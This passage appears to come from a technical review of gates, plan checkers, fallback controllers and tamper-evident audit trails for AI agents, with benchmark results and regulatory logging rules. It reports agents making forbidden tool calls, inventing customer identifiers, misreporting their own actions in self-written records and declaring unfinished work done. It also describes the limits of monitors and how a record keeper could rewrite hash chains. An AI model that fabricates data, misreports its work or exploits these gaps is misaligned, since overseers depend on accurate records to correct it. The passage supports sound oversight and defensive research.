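Kong and colleagues accept that many real constraints are incomplete or vague, and argue that certifying part of a decision is better than certifying none. A symbolic check can decide whether a plan meets a torque limit, while a neural judge can refer possible breaches of vaguer rules to a person. The record should state which kind of check each rule received.

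### Why an approved plan still needs a gate

The plan checker adds "screw 12 in hole A" to its list because the encoding gives that as the effect of inserting the screw. The real screw may go in crooked, or someone may have moved the part since the cameras recorded it. A language model carrying out the plan may also choose an action that isn't in the plan. A gate catches these problems because it tests each action against current data just before it runs.

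A gate cannot enforce every rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) starts from Fred Schneider's 2000 result about monitors, which are programs that watch another program and can stop it. Monitors can enforce safety properties, which are rules that something must never happen. They cannot enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, because at any moment the required action may still happen later.

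Suppose a refund may not exceed $42 and the agent must send the customer a confirmation afterwards (both examples are adapted from Xiao and colleagues). The gate can block a $50 refund immediately. But if the agent issues a valid refund and never sends the confirmation, there is no action for the gate to block. Xiao and colleagues' system reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end of the session, and records a violation if the agent still does not perform them. A plan checker could have found the missing confirmation before the agent issued the refund.

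*What Can Be Enforced?* also explains why AI agents fit the classic theory poorly. Some rules depend on fallible judgements, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. A gate therefore has to act before the agent does, using the information available at that point.

### LeanGuard, a gate with a proof

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built *LeanGuard*, a gate for language-model agents that use software tools. They wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that also lets people prove theorems about their programs. When the agent proposes an ordinary tool call, such as a refund, LeanGuard intercepts it, reads the relevant facts from the company's database, and combines them with a log of earlier events, so the agent cannot satisfy a rule just by asserting that the customer has agreed.

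A policy contains three kinds of rules. A *permit* authorizes a type of action, and LeanGuard denies any action that no permit covers. A *requirement* adds a condition, for example that the order belongs to the customer. A *forbid* blocks an action outright. Rules can refer to the past, so a policy can require the agent to look up a booking before changing it, or limit the agent to changing an order once.

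For a proposed call c, let p, r and f stand for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to it. LeanGuard allows the call under this condition:

allow(c) ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ p₂(c) ∨ …) ∧ (r₁(c) ∧ r₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁(c) ∧ ¬f₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ no errors

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and the program has evaluated every relevant rule without an error. Suppose an agent proposes to exchange an item before the customer has confirmed. A permit covers exchanges and the order belongs to the customer, but the requirement for confirmation fails, so LeanGuard denies the call. If the customer then confirms, the agent can send the same call again. The confirmation is valid only once and only for that exact exchange.

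The last part of the condition makes the gate *fail-closed*, so it denies an action when it cannot complete the check. Suppose a rule forbids refunds above $100 and the amount is missing from the data. LeanGuard treats the missing amount as an error and denies the call, whereas a carelessly written program might treat "the amount is above $100" as false and let the refund through.

Under the soundness theorem, any call LeanGuard allows satisfies this condition as defined in a separately written temporal logic. Sankar and colleagues proved the theorem for every policy and every history of events. The system sends a call to a tool only after LeanGuard allows it. Lean checks the proofs when an engineer builds the policy, so the gate does not have to construct a new proof for each call.

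The theorem applies to the real system only if two assumptions hold. First, the facts LeanGuard receives must match the actual state of the database and the customer's decisions. Second, every action with consequences must pass through the gate. An auditor can test the second assumption by listing all the ways the agent could change anything, including through administrator accounts and general command lines. Even if both assumptions hold, LeanGuard enforces only the written policy, and the theorem can't be used to find missing or mistaken rules.

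The researchers tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Five Qwen models of different sizes each attempted 278 tasks with and without the gate. A language model helped to draft the policies' 45 rules, and people corrected them.

Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs, compared with none when the gate was on. Task success fell from 72.7% without the gate to 68.9% when LeanGuard's message stated only that the call had not been executed. When the message also included the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, and the difference from no gate could be due to chance. The hints raised the share of denied actions that agents later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%, which is still low.

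The tests also showed how the first assumption can fail. A separate language model simulated the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly. LeanGuard correctly applied its rules to these false records. The theorem does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent.

Another feature, which the researchers tested only on recorded denials, searches for a small change that would make a denied call acceptable. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent asks to spend 70 more, the program can propose 40 and prove that the policy allows it. It found such a repair for 88 of the 252 denials that resulted from a wrong value in the call, typically in two milliseconds. The proof doesn't show whether the customer wants the changed action, so the engineers must define in advance which changes preserve the user's intent.

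A second benchmark, DTap, showed how an unsuitable policy can block legitimate work. The researchers let agents read customers' records but not change anything. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, though it stayed at about 75% in the telecom tasks, which seldom require changes. In the medical tasks, the gate blocked agents from registering patients. The gate worked correctly, but the policy made most of the jobs impossible. As in similar studies, the gate stopped many attempts to trick agents into harmful actions, but a gate on tool calls cannot stop harm that an agent does through its words alone.

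### Soteria, a checked plan with a gate

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a plan checker with a gate. Its plans have branches because an agent often cannot know what to do until a tool returns a result. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight booking. The agent plans to look up the booking, calculate its age, and cancel it if it is 24 hours old or less. Otherwise, the agent will refuse.

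The checker cannot simply replay this plan, since it does not yet know the age of the booking. It works out what could be true at each point on every branch and tests three properties:

- Every tool call must meet the tool's preconditions.
- The plan must never get stuck. If the second branch applied only above 25 hours, a booking exactly 25 hours old would fit neither branch.
- Every possible route through the plan must obey the policy.

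The cancellation plan fails the third test. The airline's policy also requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip, and the plan skips this step. Soteria returns the error to the language model, which can revise the plan up to eight times. If some rules remain unverified after that, Soteria continues with the best partly checked plan and warns the agent about those rules.

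During execution, a gate tests every call against the same rules. The agent has a simplified version of the plan, which shows the remaining steps and omits branches that no longer apply. If the gate blocks a call, the agent can look for an alternative in the plan. The plan checker can also enforce requirements that a gate cannot, such as reading a file back after writing it.

He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on 50 airline tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini:

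| Configuration | Tasks completed without a violation | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without formal checks | 44% | 13 |
| With plan checking | 46% | 10 |
| With plan checking and reusable sub-plans | 50% | 12 |
| With plan checking, sub-plans and a gate | 60% | 0 |

Plan checking alone barely reduced violations, because some plans were only partly verified and the agent could depart from any of them. The gate eliminated the remaining violations. Sub-plans, which are prechecked procedures for tasks such as refunds, made planning more reliable. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed every check, compared with 38 of 60 without.

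Soteria had no violations across 207 tasks and four language models. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 52% without enforcement and 56% with the best rival method. On 43 longer computer tasks, Soteria reduced the share that the same model completed from 30.2% to 18.6%, but raised the share completed without a violation from 11.6% to 18.6%.

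The count of zero violations is less impressive than it looks, because He and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the gate enforces, so a working gate must score zero. They also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while examining the results. When Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS, they counted violations with a separate set of rules, and some remained. The improvement in completed tasks is stronger evidence, because the benchmark measures task completion independently.

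Soteria also costs more in long conversations, because it makes a new plan whenever the customer replies. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80, up from $0.32. The longer computer tasks needed only one plan each, and the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### Why gates sometimes raise and sometimes lower success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that gates increased the number of tasks an airline agent completed, even though a gate can only refuse actions. The agent's tools carried out any properly formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of the failed runs, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. Four simple gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. A newer model,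 GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

Nearly all of the gain for GPT-4o mini came from one gate, which blocked forbidden cancellations. It stopped 161 calls, all correctly. The gate for baggage changes stopped 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. An auditor should check each gate's precision separately, because a good average can hide a gate that mostly blocks legitimate calls. Unlike LeanGuard, these gates were *fail-open*, so a call went through if the gate crashed.

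Gates did not help in retail tasks, where the tools already rejected forbidden requests. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from an encoding error that blocked corrected requests the tools would have accepted.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for a language model that checks another model's actions. In one setting it stopped 94% of rule-breaking proposals. Yet across all tests, agents completed only between 0% and 5.3% of tasks without any violation. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a permitted alternative. The extra planning and checking also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

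Both models in that study were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters. Many violations were invented customer details. In one case, a customer declined to give personal information, and the agent tried the name John Doe with the postcode 12345, which the simulated system accepted. A symbolic gate could require every identifier to come from the customer or an earlier database search. The study's checker was not a strict gate, because it let an action through after three rejections in a row, though this happened in fewer than 1.5% of runs.

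Coding agents can also give up too easily. In *AgentGuard* (2026), 55 of 300 runs with a gate lost harmless work that the agent could still have done. The main remaining problem was agents abandoning the task after a block when they could have continued safely.

The studies used different tasks and models, so the table is useful only for comparing the two figures within each row:

| Study and setting | Tasks completed without enforcement | Tasks completed with enforcement |
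|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues, retail | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Sankar and colleagues, customer service, with hints | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues, read-only policy | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Sah and colleagues, airline, 20-billion-parameter model | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| He and colleagues, airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 88.0% |

A gate raises the task success rate when a forbidden action would have spoiled the result and the tool would not have prevented it. For example, an airline agent that wrongly cancels a booking has permanently failed its task, but if the gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still give the right answer. If the tool already refuses such requests, a gate adds little benefit and can introduce errors of its own.

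Agents complete fewer tasks when a gate wrongly refuses an action, when the policy leaves no permitted way to do the job, or when the agent cannot find the permitted way. Hints and checked plans help agents find it. A gate that prevents violations can also appear to reduce performance if researchers count tasks completed with a violation as successes.

### Fallback control in physical systems

A customer can wait when a gate blocks a refund, but a car travelling at 30 m/s keeps moving while its computer looks for another plan. A physical system therefore needs a *fallback controller*, which can bring it to a safe state when no approved action is available. In the junction case described earlier, the safe state was a standstill. On a motorway, the fallback can be a cruise controller proven to keep a safe distance.

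The fallback has to be ready before anything goes wrong. Suppose a car starts with a fallback, which is a verified way to reach a safe state. Before each new manoeuvre, the car checks whether it could still reach a safe state afterwards. If it could, it can proceed with an updated fallback; otherwise, it uses the one it already has. By induction, the car always has a fallback. Lin and colleagues rely on a proof of this kind for SanDRA, their system for checking driving decisions made by a language model. The proof assumes that other road users stay within the range of behaviour modelled for them.

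SanDRA uses *reachability analysis*. For each moment in the next few seconds, it calculates every position and speed the car could have if it carried out the proposed manoeuvre. It then removes any that would lead to a collision or break an encoded rule. If none remain at some moment, the car cannot complete the manoeuvre safely.

At the junction, the language model's first choice was to accelerate and move into the right-hand lane. The set of safe states became empty at step 24 of 25, after 2.4 seconds. A check that covered only 2.3 seconds would have accepted the manoeuvre.

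Calculating the exact set is generally infeasible, so SanDRA uses a slightly larger one that contains it. If the larger set is empty, the manoeuvre is impossible. Otherwise, a path planner must still find a drivable route within the set, and the fallback must cover the case where it finds none.

The fallback also takes over if the language model gives an unusable answer, loses its connection or takes too long. GPT-4o needed 5.56 seconds on average, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 167 metres. A much smaller model on a local computer needed 0.67 seconds, and the safety check took 0.033 seconds. Checking all 12 possible manoeuvres was faster than waiting for a language model to suggest three.

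Lin and colleagues tested SanDRA in a motorway simulation, where stronger braking served as the fallback. They compared it with DiLu, a language-model driver without formal checks. They also compared two ways of predicting other cars: by their most likely movement, or by every movement that the model considers possible. The results for dense traffic on four lanes come from 30 runs of 30 steps for each version:

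| Version | Runs without a collision | Steps with fallback braking | Average steps without a collision or rule violation | Distance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | – | 8.0 | 94.8 m |
| SanDRA, likely movements | 73.3% | 6.8% | 10.9 | 93.7 m |
| SanDRA, likely movements and traffic rules | 96.7% | 25.0% | 19.9 | 68.4 m |
| SanDRA, all possible movements | 100% | 7.4% | 14.1 | 88.6 m |
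| SanDRA, all possible movements and traffic rules | 100% | 26.9% | 20.9 | 70.1 m |

The third version still had one collision in 30 runs, although it used the fallback in a quarter of all steps. It checked manoeuvres only against what other cars would probably do. When another car did something else, the simulated car could already be where braking did not help. The versions that allowed for every possible movement of other cars had no collisions in any of the three traffic settings.

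Adding the traffic rules improved compliance, but the best version still satisfied all the rules in only about 21 of 30 steps. The rules also made the car brake hard far more often and cover about a fifth less distance. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the harder braking and shorter distance to most runs starting with the car too close to the one in front. Frequent fallback braking can endanger the driver behind, so an auditor should examine how often the fallback takes over as well as how many collisions it prevents.

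## Recording a decision so that an outsider can reconstruct it

When an auditor asks about a screw that a robot tightened six months ago, the screw may be inside a finished car and the rules may have changed twice. The facts behind the gate's decision are available only if the system stored them when the decision was made. The auditor may never have seen the system, so the record has to be understandable without help from the people who built it.

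### What the record must hold

The table shows a complete entry for one action, tightening screw 12 in hole A. Most of the thread, material and tool facts come from the example by Wickramarachchi and colleagues, and the other details are illustrative. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash.

| Item | Entry | Why an outsider needs it |
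|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42:07 | To find the rules in force at that moment |
| Raw input | Wrist image 88120, hash 9f2c…; force log 5521, hash 41d7… | To compare the facts with the sensor data |
| Facts, with source and confidence | Screw 12 has an M3 thread (vision model, 0.70) and a Phillips head (vision model, 0.90); tool 1 is a Phillips driver (vision model, 0.82); hole A has an M3 thread and is in Al6061 (design file C, 1.00); screw 12 is in hole A (position sensor, 0.99); tool 1 is on the arm (controller, 1.00) | To see what the rules took as true and which source to question |
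| Versions | Vision model 3.1; rule set 12; torque table 7; plan checker 2.4 | To rerun the same rules, and to find other decisions that a faulty version affected |
| Rules applied | Threads match: passed. Driver fits screw head: passed. Limit for M3 in Al6061: 0.60 Nm | To locate the step in dispute |
| Alternatives rejected | Screw 11: M4 thread (vision model, 0.88) does not match hole A | To see whether a wrong fact ruled out a better choice |
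| Checker results | Plan 310 passed at 10:41:52; gate allowed 0.58 Nm at 10:42:07 | To confirm that the checks came before the action |
| Human interventions | None | To know who else took part in the decision |
| Action and outcome | Tightened screw 12; peak torque 0.57 Nm; torque verified at 10:42:11 | To compare the approved action with the real one |
| Hashes | Previous entry c03b…; this entry 7ae1… | To detect later changes |

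The entry includes the type of screw head, which was missing from the published example. It also states "none" for human interventions, because a blank could also mean that an intervention went unrecorded. A real system should record the decision before the robot moves and add the outcome afterwards as a second, linked entry. Otherwise a crash during tightening could leave no record of the approval.

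A program can reject incomplete entries in a decision record. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes this for official decisions that a language model helps to draft. Every claim must link to evidence or be labelled as an assumption for a person to approve. Every item the model writes must record the model version, the prompt version, the documents retrieved and any human edits. Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples but gives no measurements.

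### Rerunning the rules

An auditor can test whether the record is complete by using it to repeat the decision:

1. Load the stored versions of the rules, the torque table and the checker.
2. Give them the stored facts and the requested action, and nothing else.
3. Compare the result of each rule, and the final decision, with the entry.

A rule engine is deterministic, so a rerun should give the same results as the original. If the head type were missing from the entry, the rerun would stop at the rule about drivers, and the auditor would know that the original decision had used a fact nobody stored.

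Recording the versions of the rules and tables is as important as recording the facts. Suppose engineers have since lowered the limit for hole A from 0.60 to 0.55 Nm. A rerun with the current table would reject the request for 0.58 Nm, and an action that was allowed at the time would look like a violation. The rerun also needs the original date, because some rules depend on it, such as the delivery times in the purchasing addendum. If the gate read a customer's booking from a database, the entry must include the values it read, because the database will have changed.

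Rerunning a planner may not reproduce the plan under audit. If two purchasing schedules cost the same, an optimiser may return one today and the other tomorrow. The auditor should therefore run the checker on the stored plan.

A successful rerun shows that the decision follows from the stored facts and rules, but not that those facts were true.

### Why the neural part may give a different answer

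Running the vision model again on the same image may not produce "M3, 0.70". The supplier may have replaced or withdrawn the model. Many language models choose their words partly at random. Even without deliberate randomness, the order of the arithmetic can affect the result, because computers round after each step. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice, each sum is rounded from 100.4 back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor may group millions of additions differently from one run to the next. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the result from M3 to M4 when the two scores are close.

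The system should therefore store the network's output as it was when the rules used it, together with the model version, its settings and the raw input. If an input image is too large or too private for the audit trail, the company can keep it elsewhere and put its hash in the entry. An auditor can use the hash to check that an image produced later is the original, but a rerun needs the image itself, because nobody can rebuild it from the hash.

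Rerunning the network is still useful as a separate test. If ten runs on the same image give M3 six times and M4 four times, the auditor learns that the fact is unreliable, but not which value the network returned when the original decision was made.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that investigate computer failures. A *live* replay repeats the old plan on the real systems, which have usually changed since. A *mock* replay gives a model the stored results of the original tool calls and compares its conclusions with the original ones. A company can use mock replay to test a new model on old cases without touching live systems.

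### When an agent writes its own record

Vispute and Kadam of Oracle designed a record in which an agent states at every step why it acts, what it observes and what it concludes. They capture this immediately because different reasons can lead to the same action. An agent might check a database's connection service because it checks every layer in order, or because it noticed a particular error code. The tool calls would be identical, so nobody could recover the reason from them later.

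In the main example, users cannot connect to a database. The agent first looks up the database's network name and finds three addresses. It then discovers that the connection service on the third machine is down, revises its plan and traces the fault to a lack of memory. The final entry cites steps 2, 3 and 4 as evidence and omits step 1, which only ruled out a possible cause. It also lists two rejected explanations, a wrong network name and a broken network.

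These links let an auditor find a gap in the second rejection in a minute. The entry rules out a broken network, giving "all nodes reachable" as the reason and step 1 as the evidence. But step 1 was only a name lookup, which returns addresses without testing whether the machines there respond. The diagnosis may well be right, but the cited evidence does not support this part of it.

Vispute and Kadam accept that an agent's stated reasons may be rationalisations, so they add three independent logs of its tool calls, shell commands and file changes. The agent cannot edit these logs. A program compares them with the agent's own record and looks for actions the agent omitted, invented or misreported. In one case, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region, but the request was for Ashburn. The comparison can check only the agent's actions, not its stated reasons.

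There is little measured evidence for this design. Vispute and Kadam estimate that a ten-step investigation would take up 25 to 130 kilobytes, compared with about 560 for a common method that saves the agent's full state at every step. These figures describe a stylised case, and a full evaluation is still to come.

### Hash chains

An audit trail is weak evidence if the company that keeps it can quietly edit it. A *hash chain* makes edits visible by including the hash of each entry in the calculation of the next:

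h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. Suppose entry 2 records a torque of 0.64 Nm, above the limit, and someone later changes it to 0.58. A program that recomputes h(2) gets a value that doesn't match the stored one. If the forger replaces the stored h(2) as well, the stored h(3) no longer matches, because the system calculated it from the old h(2). The forger has to replace every later hash too.

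*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that stores records this way. The library has six types of entry: a source, a retrieval, a data transformation, a model's output, a decision and a person's sign-off. Each entry links to the ones it depends on, so a reviewer can follow the links from a decision back to the original documents. Recording an entry took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding it to a plain list. This is 93 times slower but negligible next to a model call that takes tens of milliseconds. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds.

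Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted and inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the library detected every change. The mathematics already implies this result, so the trials confirm that the code works.

However, someone who controls the storage can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. At the speed Nakrani measured for long chains, rebuilding 100,000 entries would take about four seconds. They can also delete the newest entries, and the remaining chain will still be consistent. Regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service, would expose both kinds of tampering. If the company does this every night, a forger can rewrite only the current day's entries without being caught. Nakrani leaves this step to future work.

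A chain also does not reveal an entry that the system never wrote. To detect missing entries, an auditor needs an independent count. If the screwdriver's own counter shows 5,000 tightenings and the trail holds 4,990, ten entries are missing. Finally, a chain preserves false entries as well as true ones, including a vision model's mislabeling of an M4 screw as M3.

### The right action on the wrong authority

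An intact record of a correct action can still cite a rule that did not apply. This matters when rules change. A company that withdraws a policy will search for the decisions that relied on it, and wrong citations will lead the company to the wrong decisions.

Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, tested how often this happens. Phi-4, a small language model, had to choose an action in five invented office scenarios and cite the records that governed it. A search supplied up to four of 13 records, which included drafts, expired waivers, research notes and narrow exceptions as well as valid policies. Salas ran each scenario three times. In the direct version, the model read the records and answered at once. In a second version, the model first signalled whether a case needed a policy. If it did, a separate call judged which records applied, and the system stored that choice before the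 model settled on an action. A third version ran this extra check on every case:

| Version | Expected action | Runs with a wrong citation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 of 15 | 6 | 15 |
| Check when signalled | 15 of 15 | 0 | 21 |
| Check on every case | 15 of 15 | 2 | 26 |

(All three versions also shared 15 calls for planning the search.)

A test of actions alone would have found no difference. The direct version never cited a draft or an expired waiver, the mistakes Salas warns about. All six of its errors came from the two scenarios in which no record governed the case. For a harmless visual change to an internal tool, it cited an exception for internal tools and a standard for the public brand. For an unresolved proposal about biometrics, it cited a research note. The model seems to have had trouble answering that nothing applied, so a record format should offer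 "no governing rule found" as an explicit option.

The study is small, and Salas wrote all the scenarios. The better versions also used more model calls, so the gain may come from the extra calls rather than from storing the choice. A larger model might make fewer such errors.

In another test, an agent had to complete six tasks to register a new supplier, but the evidence for a data-protection agreement was invalid. The direct version marked the job finished in all three runs, even though the model had reviewed its own plan. Salas's system checked the evidence against a written definition of "done" and did not close the job. In a further test, the privacy policy changed after the agent had done the work. Salas's system had stored which tasks depended on that policy, so it repeated only one task in each of three runs. The version without this information repeated all six each time. Both versions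 ended up compliant.

Salas also tried an automatic completeness check, which blocked a decision if the documents lacked a required kind of authority. On 30 new sets of documents, it blocked all 23 that reviewers had judged incomplete, but also all seven that were complete. It did no better than a rule that blocks everything, so a completeness check like Moghaddam's needs to be tested on complete entries written by people who did not design the check.

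### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems are mainly those with certain sensitive uses and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

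The Act sets out minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, Article 12 does not mention facts, confidence scores or rule versions. A company could therefore keep logs that meet the wording of the law but do not allow anyone to rerun the decision.

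Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) also sets a six-month minimum for organisations that use a system (BAUER GROUP, *Record-Keeping*). Article 18 requires the technical documentation to be kept for ten years from the system's release (Flux Point Studios). Six months is a poor default for logs because disputes over contracts and injuries often begin later, when a company might still have a full description of its system but no record of the disputed decision.

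These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| High-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
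| Safety parts of machinery, under separate machinery rules | by 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | only after a significant change in design |

The amendments move machinery out of the main regime, but the European Union requires the machinery rules to reflect the same logging and retention duties. Whether those duties would cover the screw robot depends on what a failure of its vision model could cause, because a component that only automates work or controls quality counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety. The purchasing planner is not a listed use, so the Act's logging duties would not normally apply to it. Its owner still needs records that link each order to the contract clauses behind it, in case the supplier disputes the order.

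### Data recorders in automated vehicles

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on approving automated driving systems in cars, buses, lorries and quadricycles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The regulation is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), so the objection period cannot end before late January 2027.

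UN News (2026) reports that vehicles will need a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight. A correction from April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s covers 210 metres in the seven seconds before the event. The recording requirements changed again in June, so manufacturers should rely on the final text.

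The working group on recorders has also agreed on a definition of "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). If a recorder stores these objects and the images, an investigator can compare the facts the car used with the scene in front of it. As of February, the group had not decided whether the storage must survive a fire.

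A recorder that saves images only around certain events is suited to investigating crashes but much less useful for checking everyday compliance. If a car follows too closely for an hour without incident, the recorder may save no images. To audit the safe-distance rule, a manufacturer would have to log the gap, both speeds and the rule's result continuously, which takes far less space than video.

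### Model records in Canadian finance

*Guideline E-23* from Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), tells banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, including AI models, from 1 May 2027. For every model with more than negligible risk, the inventory must show the version, the date it went into use, the data sources, the other models or systems it depends on, the approved uses and the known limitations. It must also name the owner, developer, reviewer and approver.

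A model inventory records each model, not each decision. If a bank refuses a loan, the inventory can show that a committee approved version 4 of the credit model for that purpose, but not which income figure the model used for this applicant. The two kinds of record work best together when the decision record names the model version and the inventory shows who approved that version and what weaknesses they knew about.

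OSFI defines a model broadly enough to include methods based on expert judgement as well as statistics. A bank with a neuro-symbolic system would be wise to list the encoded rules as well as the neural network, since a change to either can reverse a decision. The duty still applies if the bank buys the system from a vendor. When banks asked about vendors that refuse to share documentation, OSFI made no exception and left each institution to obtain what it needs.

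## Explaining a decision and challenging it

A complete record shows an outsider how a system reached its decision. Someone who disagrees with the decision still has to work out which part is wrong, because that determines what evidence they need and who can correct the error.

### What a challenge can target

| Target | Example of a challenge | Evidence that bears on it | Who can supply or settle it |
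|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Screw 12 has an M4 thread, not M3 | A measurement of the screw, or the stored image | Whoever holds the screw or the image |
| The encoding of a rule | The bakery contract sets a penalty of €100, but the program applies €1,000 | The contract text beside the encoded rule | Anyone who can read both |
| The interpretation | "Volume" means units ordered, not units delivered | Definitions, past dealings between the parties, court decisions | The parties, or a court if they disagree |
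| The ranking of rules | A car should leave its lane rather than fail to give way | The law, if it ranks the rules; otherwise an analysis of the risks | Engineers and lawyers can propose a ranking; an authority or court can reject it |
| The goal | The planner should avoid delays, not just minimise cost | The organisation's approved policy | Managers, or a legislature for a public programme |

Encoding errors are easy to confuse with questions of interpretation. An engineer can correct a formula that differs from a clear text, but has no authority to choose between readings when the text supports two.

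What is being challenged also determines how many decisions a successful challenge affects. A misread screw thread may affect one screw, but a wrong penalty in an encoded rule affects every bill since the engineers installed the rule. After any finding that a rule was encoded wrongly, an auditor should therefore search the audit trail for other decisions that used the same version.

### Why this plan, and why not another

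The symbolic layer answers "why this?" by listing the facts and rules that led to the result, as with the torque limit for hole A.

Such a list is less helpful for a plan that an optimiser has chosen, because it can show that the plan obeys every rule, but many other plans may obey them too. People who dispute a plan usually have another one in mind and want a *contrastive explanation* of why the system chose this plan rather than that one. A program can produce one by adding the alternative as a constraint and solving the problem again. If it finds a plan, it compares that plan's score on the optimiser's objective with the original's. If no plan exists, it reports a minimal set of conflicting constraints.

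This invented example uses the terms of Addendum No. 3. On 1 August, a factory has no stock of the part and needs 120 units by 30 September and another 80 by 31 October. The regular supplier has a minimum order of 150 units, charges $11.30 each for orders of 150 to 299, and now takes ten weeks to deliver. A distributor sells any quantity at $14.00 each and delivers in two weeks. The planner buys all 200 units from the distributor for $2,800, and the purchasing manager asks two questions.

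*Why not buy everything from the regular supplier?* The program adds a constraint forbidding purchases from the distributor and finds no plan. The conflict involves this constraint, the empty stock, the need for 120 units by 30 September, and the regular supplier's ten-week delivery time, which would put the parts' arrival at 10 October. The minimum order is not part of the conflict, so negotiating a lower one would not help.

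*Why not buy just the October units from the regular supplier?* The program now requires at least 80 units from that supplier and finds a plan in which the factory buys 120 units from the distributor for $1,680 and the minimum order of 150 from the supplier for $1,695. The total is $3,375, which is $575 more than the original plan.

The second answer gives the manager grounds for a challenge. The extra $575 also buys 70 spare units, at about $8.21 each. If the factory needs them later, buying them then would cost at least $10.90 each under the addendum. The planner applied the contract correctly, but its goal gave leftover stock no value, so the manager should challenge the goal.

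Someone has to translate each question into a constraint, and if they do it carelessly, they will get the answer to a different question. For example, "Why not use the regular supplier?" could mean buying all of the units from that supplier or buying some of them, and only the first is impossible.

### Changing one disputed fact

A *counterfactual* test changes one disputed fact, keeps the rest of the stored record unchanged, and reruns the decision. If the result stays the same, that fact alone did not determine the outcome. If the result changes, the fact is worth investigating.

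Suppose the manager says that the company has already bought 600 units this quarter, so the supplier's minimum should be 100. The factory could then buy the October units in an order of 100 at $12.00 each, bringing the plan's total cost to $2,880. The original plan is still cheaper, so this does not change the decision. Suppose instead the manager says that the company placed the order on 31 July and the system misdated it. If a timestamped email confirms this, the six-week delivery time applies, all 200 units can come from the supplier by 11 September, and the cost falls by $540 to $2,260.

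Testing facts one at a time can miss corrections that change the decision only in combination. If the distributor's price were $15.50, buying everything there would cost $3,100, still cheaper than the mixed plan at $3,555. The lower minimum alone wouldn't change the decision either. With both corrections, the mixed plan would cost $3,060 and be chosen instead.

The program must also recalculate everything that depends on the changed fact. For example, if a tester changes the thread of hole A from M3 to M4, the program must take the torque limit from a different row of the table.

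### A disputed food benefit

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, describe a real case that suits this test. It concerns CalFresh, California's version of the main US food-assistance programme. In 2020, San Diego County ended the benefits of a man who lived alone because his income was too high. The county counted two sources of monthly income:

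| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages | $728.11 |
| Unemployment benefit | $1,950.30 |
| Total | $2,678.41 |
| Ordinary income limit for one person | $1,354.00 |
| Higher limit for some households | $2,082.00 |

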